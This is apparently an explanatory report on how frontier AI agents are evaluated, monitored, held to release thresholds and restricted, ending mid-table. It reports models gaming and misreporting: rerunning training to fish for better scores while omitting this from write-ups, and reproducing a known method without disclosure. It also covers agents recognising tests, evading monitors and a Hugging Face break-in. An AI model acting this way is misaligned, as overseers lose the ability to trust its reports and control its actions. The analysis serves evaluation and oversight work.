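Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch had to check the work itself, and anyone testing an agent on open-ended tasks should expect to do the same.

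While Epoch was finishing the study, the companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so these models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out. Because they had probably trained on the paper, their scores are weak evidence of their ability to invent, and a developer that reuses this kind of test needs a new paper each time.

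The test covered one invention, and the models worked alone. In a real laboratory, researchers would suggest ideas and catch mistakes, and a model could greatly speed up their work even if it couldn't replace them. A developer worried about faster research in general would need to measure that speedup separately.

### How often the agent misbehaves unprompted

In an ability test, testers ask the agent to do something harmful. Next, they give it ordinary work and count how often it does something harmful without being asked. For example, they might leave an administrator's password within reach while the agent repairs a program, and see whether it uses the password without permission.

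Testers will often see no serious misbehaviour, but this does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So after 1,000 trials with no failures, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that does a million tasks a day could misbehave 3,000 times a day. To bring the limit down to one event a day, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

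The trials also have to be independent and similar to real use. If testers write 20 scenarios and run each 50 times, they have 1,000 runs but may learn little more than they would from 20 independent trials. If 20 independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 14%.

An agent that recognises a test is a worse problem, because it may behave well in every trial and badly in use. The rule of three gives no protection in that case. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that the group's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight changes how models behave.

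Testers can look for signs that the agent has recognised a test in its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. But a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention testing is weak evidence that the model didn't notice. Testers can also run the same scenario in a crude version and a realistic one. If the agent misuses the password in 0 of 500 crude trials and 12 of 500 realistic ones, the crude trials are probably useless.

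The best check is probably the developer's own records of internal use, because employees give the agent real work. If they had already given it 500,000 tasks without an incident, the upper limit on the incident rate, by the rule of three, would be about six per million tasks. This estimate assumes that the company's monitors would have noticed every incident and that customers will use the agent in much the same way. The check also requires employees to use the agent before anyone knows whether it is safe.

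### Testing the safeguards

If an agent is capable of harm and might cause it, the release decision depends on the safeguards. Testers should attack the safeguards about as hard as a real opponent would, in the configuration that customers will get. For refusal training, this means paying skilled people to get around it and recording how long they take. For a monitor of the agent's actions, testers can plant harmful actions in otherwise normal transcripts and count how many the monitor flags.

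Suppose the monitor catches 95% of the planted actions. If the agent misbehaves 3,000 times a day, 150 cases still go undetected. The real number could be much higher, because the actions testers plant may be easier to spot than those of an agent trying to avoid notice. The monitor must also raise few false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of a million daily tasks, staff have 10,000 alarms to read every day, and they will probably start skimming.

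Safeguards can also fail for organisational reasons that no test of the model would reveal. As examples, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. A tester can check coverage by comparing the list of places where the agent runs with the list of places the monitors cover. To check the response, the tester could stage an unannounced alarm and time how long someone takes to stop the agent.

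### Writing the judgement

Finally, someone has to write down why the results support release, restriction or delay. The document should state the claim, the evidence for each part of it, the assumptions, and what would overturn the claim. If a test found no danger, readers should be able to tell whether it was strong enough to find any.

Anthropic seems to have been right in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but the report didn't establish this. It relied partly on a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own evaluations and because nobody had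 publicly reported the model automating any key field. Some of that evidence appeared only after the release.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators should try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. This would also improve the developer's own document by encouraging the developer to replace vague claims such as "the model is safe to deploy" with ones a reviewer can test, such as "our monitor catches at least 95% of unauthorised uses of a password".

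### Who should do the testing

Developers do most of the testing today, with good reason. Their staff can start while the model is still in training, and they have its weights, training data and records of internal use. But they work for a company that may lose a lot of money if they find a reason to delay the release. Outside testers don't have this conflict of interest, but they see only what the developer shows them.

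Outside evaluators used to run most of their tests shortly before release, on the finished model. Apollo Research argues that such a test could not have caught the agent that broke into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. This is the main argument for embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company over a longer period.

The terms vary widely. OpenAI announced its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

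| Tester | Access | Right to publish | Developer's right to redact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own staff | Potentially everything, from the start of training | The company decides, subject to the law | The company edits its own report |
| US government | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release | Details of the scheme withheld | No public terms |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Publishes some findings | Depends on its agreement with the developer |
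| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like", for a team of six | Publishes its own reports; Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can say that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
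| METR at OpenAI | Model checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Publishes independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Its own report, but nothing on internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |
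| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Publishes findings as work progresses, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |

Government institutes have no commercial stake in the result, and their staff can use classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. But the institutes see only the models that developers volunteer. Thirty days is enough for METR's ability tests but short for a study of how a model behaves in training and internal use. Apollo Research's team has four months for such a study.

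Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company. METR has the broadest access of any outside evaluator. Its team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions.

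METR's first report under this arrangement shows what such access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and could tell readers that "roughly two" would have been a better summary. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

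However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, out of concern that the details could help other developers speed up. Readers got METR's conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but they can't check the reasoning. Redaction was lighter in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

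OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-level access in September, and Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the same of its own terms. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for safety before release, because nobody outside can examine those models.

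Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR can't act as a real check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published a finding that differed from Anthropic's public account. That finding is some evidence of independent judgement, but it doesn't address the concern about access. An evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report has a reason to soften the report, even if nobody makes a threat.

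A law could deal with much of this without choosing the evaluator or the tests. It could set an earliest date for access, stop the developer from ending the work early, and let the evaluator publish a list of what the developer refused or redacted. Someone outside the company, such as a regulator with a duty of confidentiality, should also see the full text. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps, but the committee is part of the organisation under review.

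## How to set a threshold that blocks release

A test result blocks a release only if someone has decided in advance which results will do so. Otherwise, the model's developers have to judge a bad score just before the planned launch, when they can nearly always find a reason to discount it. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards become compulsory. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these first among the elements it compares across twelve companies' policies. Developers can also set thresholds for estimated risk, the quality of safeguards, the agent's observed behaviour or the model's general capability.

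| Threshold on | What it measures | What crossing it requires | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | What the agent can do when testers try hard to make it succeed | Stated safeguards before release, or a halt if none are good enough | A weak test makes a dangerous agent look safe |
| Estimated risk | The probability and severity of harm, with safeguards counted | Better safeguards or a narrower release, until the estimate falls | Nobody has data on catastrophes that haven't happened |
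| Adequacy of safeguards | How often the safeguards stop an attack or a harmful action | Repairs before release | Real attackers may be cleverer than the testers |
| Observed misbehaviour | How often the agent does something serious that nobody asked for | Retraining, tighter permissions or delay | Rare events need huge samples, and the agent may recognise a test |
| General strength | Training compute, or how well the model predicts text | A pause in development until oversight improves | The measure is only loosely related to any particular danger |

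The best kind of threshold depends on the harm. If an agent sometimes deletes the wrong file, the developer will soon have enough cases to measure the error rate and set a limit on it. The developer can't wait for cases to accumulate if the harm is an agent shutting down a power grid. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend setting capability thresholds before deployment for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse.

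Estimated risk is closest to what people care about, but it is very hard to measure. Suppose a company puts the chance that its agent causes a $1 billion disaster this year at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is $100,000, which is tiny next to the agent's revenue. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million. No test the company could run would reliably distinguish between the two probabilities.

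### How three companies define the danger

The current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and all address agents that escape human control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) alongside its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations.

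| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated AI research | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost; or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | "High": as useful as giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer. "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or new model generations in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months | "Acceleration": AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. "Automation": models can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
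| Loss of control | A heavily used agent with wide access could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier | Three tiers, mostly exploratory; in the highest, monitoring can't reliably detect an agent evading control | The model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out its seriously undermining human control |
| What crossing requires | A published risk analysis and planned safeguards; a delay only in some competitive situations | At High, strong security; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Acceptable remaining risk before external or high-risk internal use; development can continue |
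| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The "appropriate governance function" |

Anthropic's threshold for research speed is lower than OpenAI's, but OpenAI has to halt development if it crosses its threshold, while Anthropic doesn't. If AI tripled the pace of progress for a year, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold speed-up in its Critical definition. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially".

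Anthropic defines doubling as two years' worth of progress in one. In its example, a normal year combines three times as much compute with algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares progress with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work.

How much faster models are improving is hard to measure even with good access. METR's November estimate for Anthropic's models, mentioned in the previous section, ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of 2 times falls inside that range, so the company could defend saying either that it had been crossed or that it hadn't, unless its policy specifies which to assume when the estimate is uncertain.

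A speed-up also shows only once the model that caused it is already in use. OpenAI therefore calls its fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator" and the superhuman research agent a leading one. A developer could add an earlier warning based on the share of AI research and development that AI itself leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks this share, which Anthropic put at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A policy could require stronger security when that share reaches, say, 40%, before anyone knows whether overall progress has doubled.

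An agent reaches the second tier of OpenAI's loss-of-control thresholds when it can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. It reaches the third tier when monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control. Evidence that an agent has moved from the second tier to the third would therefore have to come partly from monitors it can already fool, so it would be safer to put the strictest requirements at the second tier.

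OpenAI's older framework lists long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long harmful operation without human direction) only as a "research category". Having this ability doesn't directly block a model's release. If the model is also rated High or Critical in another area, such as cybersecurity, OpenAI must write a report on its safeguards against the model acting on its own.

### A recent decision about Critical capability

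Whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability can depend on a few adjectives, such as "hardened". A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

In July 2026, OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High, the level below the threshold. News then emerged that an agent running on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if the break-in didn't cross it. Another expert suggested that a model might have to show a more severe exploit, such as one that takes deep control of an operating system. Wildeford's reading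 fits the part of the definition about carrying out a whole attack, and the other expert's fits the part about flaws of every severity. The definition also refers to "many" systems, and a single break-in couldn't settle how many that means.

OpenAI later announced, based on test results and expert assessments, that it could no longer rule out Critical capability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't show that they were under it, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This is the right default for a severe harm, because otherwise a developer could avoid a threshold by testing less.

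*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's framework never defines the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The framework requires a halt until OpenAI has specified them, so the company decides both when the halt starts and what would end it.

### Acceptable risk in the EU and unreasonable risk in New York

The EU's Code of Practice has no numerical limit, but it restricts how companies that sign it can set their own. For dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also explain how it uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail.

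OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to satisfy the Code. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level, and to record the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users will probably get more out of it later. But the framework doesn't define "acceptable" as a probability, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster or insist on 1 in a million.

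OpenAI's two frameworks cover different sizes of disaster. The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, as California's law does. The *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the duty to halt development, covers risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The ban that New York dropped from the RAISE Act would have covered releases that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A court could have found a release unlawful even if the developer had followed its own framework.

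Governor Hochul had complained that the bill wasn't specific enough. The word "unreasonable" was only part of the problem, since courts use it routinely in negligence cases. But in those cases someone has usually been hurt already, and the court can ask what precautions would have prevented it. Under the bill, New York's attorney general might have had to prove that a release was unreasonably dangerous before anything went wrong, and developers would have had to guess what a judge would think. The legislature could have kept the ban and presumed a release reasonable if the developer met a written criterion that the regulator had approved. That would have given developers some certainty without letting them set the limit alone.

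### Writing a criterion that people can apply

Suppose a company's policy forbids releasing an agent that poses "an unacceptable risk of unauthorised actions". Two managers could reach opposite decisions about the same agent under this policy. A usable version needs to specify what to measure, a safety margin, a required safeguard, a decision rule and who judges. The numbers below are illustrative.

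The company could measure how often the agent takes a serious action without being told to. It has to define "serious" so that a reviewer can check for it in a log. Examples could include using a password that nobody gave the agent or destroying data that has no backup. If this happens once per 100,000 tasks and customers give the agent 2 million tasks a day, it would happen 20 times a day. A monitor that stops 95% of these actions would leave one a day.

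Whether one serious action a day is acceptable depends on how the company defines "serious". It might be acceptable if most of these actions are lost folders, since human employees lose folders too. But if they are break-ins to other companies' servers, that rate means 365 break-ins a year. This example assumes that the company means the milder kind and sets its limit at one a day.

The agent is then exactly at the limit, so any error in the estimates could put it over. If real actions are harder to spot than the ones testers planted, the monitor might stop only 80%, and four a day would get through. If customers also use the agent twice as much as expected, eight a day would get through. The company could require a rate five times lower, or one per 500,000 tasks. With a monitor that stops 95%, one serious action would then get through every five days. With one that stops 80%, four would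 get through every five days, which is still within the limit. This margin would not cover both a weak monitor and a doubling of use.

By the rule of three, the company would need 1.5 million tasks without a serious action to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per 500,000. It probably can't write that many realistic tests, but it might reach that number by using the agent internally for a few months.

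The required safeguard is the monitor. It has to block an action before it takes effect, because an alarm after the agent has deleted the data doesn't help much. It must also run everywhere the agent runs, and the agent should stop if the monitor fails. The decision rule could then look like this:

| Highest plausible rate of serious actions | Share the monitor stops | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
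| Up to 1 per 500,000 tasks | At least 95% | Release |
| Above that, up to 1 per 100,000 | At least 95% | Release to selected customers, with a cap of 400,000 tasks a day |
| Above 1 per 100,000, or unknown | Any | Hold |
| Any | Below 95%, or unknown | Hold |

The cap in the second row keeps the expected number of unstopped actions at one every five days, the same as in a full release. A missing result leads to a hold, so nobody can speed up a launch by skipping a test.

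Finally, before testing starts, the company should name a judge whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. An outside evaluator should check the count of serious actions. If the chief executive can overrule the judge, the policy should require a published explanation. The test result should expire when the company gives the agent a significant new tool, such as access to bank accounts, because the old rate no longer applies to the product.

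A criterion like this suits harms that happen often enough to measure. It would do little about an agent that behaves well for millions of tasks and then does something catastrophic. The company would still need a capability threshold for that risk.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

All of these criteria apply to one company at a time. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all the leading developers would share, based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the *i*-th token that actually came, its average loss over *N* tokens is

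$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2, or a loss of about 0.69, means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). It measures the model after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text, on internal code that OpenAI keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim,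 2026). Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to current chain-of-thought monitoring.

The main advantage of using perplexity is that developers don't have to guess the danger in advance. Perplexity should change when the model improves at almost anything, including abilities that a narrower test, such as one for hacking, would miss. Developers can also predict it fairly well before a training run starts, so they could stop before the dangerous model exists.

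Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an agent. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. If developers capped only pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

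The companies' numbers aren't comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Davidmanheim also notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. For example, two models might predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71, so the second looks much closer to Pachocki's limit.

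Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, since both models would score 0.25. The developers would also need to use the same test passages and keep them out of everyone's training data, so an outside body should probably hold the passages and run the test. Reinforcement learning is a harder problem. Pachocki allowed for "other measurements", and one of them would have to measure the finished agent's abilities so that the agreement could limit them. The agreement would then need good capability tests after all, but perplexity could still serve as a warning that a model may have abilities nobody has tested.

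### Moving the line

Critics often complain that companies loosen their thresholds as their models approach them, and Anthropic's record partly supports them. Its first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. The next version dropped the buffer, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish it. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that its third level of security must withstand. Eight days later, it applied that level to a model for the first time.

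The most important change for agents came in July 2026, when Anthropic decided that its research threshold would not apply if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explains that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may well continue instead of accelerating. The new threshold makes sense as a definition of runaway improvement, but it could miss heavy dependence on AI to build AI, as at a company whose progress is steady only because AI now does most of the research.

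The largest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the company's promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that the company won't follow in practice. GovAI is probably right about the new text, since a promise that a company plans to break is worse than none. But outsiders now have good reason to expect that Anthropic will revise other commitments when they become hard to keep.

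Developers need to be able to change thresholds, because the early ones were often crude. OpenAI, for example, downgraded autonomy to a research category partly because it thought the threat was too poorly understood to measure. A simple safeguard would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. For the current model, the developer would report the result under both the old and new thresholds.

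### Exceptions for what competitors do

All three companies may take their rivals into account. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment.

Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses its research threshold if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures. If it has no clear lead and even one close competitor lacks such measures, it makes no such promise, but says it would strongly consider a pause. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. If this comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved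 by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

The argument is fairly convincing for misuse. If criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, holding back another one protects few people. But the argument doesn't work for harm that an agent causes on its own initiative. If a rival's agent takes 20 serious unauthorised actions a day, releasing a second agent with the same record raises the total to 40. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this difference. It counts the models already available to the public when it assesses the remaining risk of misuse, but doesn't list them as a factor for automated research or misalignment. It does compare its security with other companies' in both cases.

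A rule for agents could copy that distinction and allow no exception for actions an agent takes without instruction. For misuse, a developer claiming the exception should have to name the rival model and show that it is as capable and as easy to misuse. Otherwise, two companies could each relax their safeguards because the other had.

### Replacing measurement with judgement

Developers have also moved away from letting tests alone decide the outcome. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its predetermined evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage so that it wouldn't have to rely on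 those assessments alone. OpenAI describes its decisions as a holistic judgement, and Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google's policy still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that self-improvement was the only tracked danger without an external evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card.

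Anthropic answers that predetermined tests can miss new dangers or flag danger too early, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. That is true, and METR's task set, which has become saturated, shows how quickly a good test can become useless. But these problems only justify using judgement to find dangers that the tests miss. A developer could keep its fixed tests as a minimum and let its experts block a model that passes them. If the experts want to release a model that fails, an outside reviewer should have to agree.

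## How a release is held, restricted or reversed, and by whom

In 2026, Anthropic held back several of its models, and the US government pushed Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict theirs. Congress has not passed a law for blocking the release of dangerous AI models, so officials relied on export controls and private requests. The EU has been able to enforce such a law since August, and several American drafts would create one.

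### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* reports that Mythos exposed tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and finds that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

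The restriction gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers could use a similar model. Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic kept a counterpart, Mythos 5, for restricted use.

### The Commerce Department forces two models offline

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the launch. The letter ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users'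 nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening.

The reason was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the two sides disagreed about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

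Outsiders couldn't tell which account was right because the government didn't publish its evidence. But even if Sacks's account was right, the order suited the problem poorly. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix it would have lost access.

The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has often done this with chip sales to China. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that one of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specific countries, such as Russia and China, although the order covered all foreign nationals. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible, especially for a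 model's weights. But customers who use a model online never receive the weights, and export controls haven't traditionally covered foreign use of American online software.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, assesses model risks. The bureau partially reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), and both models were available again by 1 July.

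### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and Sam Altman called the change "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that the White House approved the companies and organisations that got access. The White House's science and cybersecurity offices took part in the talks.

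According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The delay lasted only 12 days, but because OpenAI had formally agreed to it, there was no order to challenge in court.

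### Anthropic's pauses in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several delays that the company had chosen itself. Some press reports ran them together, but they affect different stages of a model's life:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests. Amodei said that the classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models, as quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.
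- It had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

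The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later training run can presumably start from better methods.

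Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. Keeping to the rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

These estimates measure how much time the world gains, but Anthropic's stated aim was to make its next model safer and harder to steal. A delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives could still prevent the theft of a model's weights. Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory, which leaves the decision with a company that loses money while the delay lasts.

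### Legal powers to block a model

A power to block a release needs a standard, which is the level of danger the government has to find, and a burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is unclear. The routes below differ on both, and only the first two are in force.

| Route | Standard | Burden of proof | Speed | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
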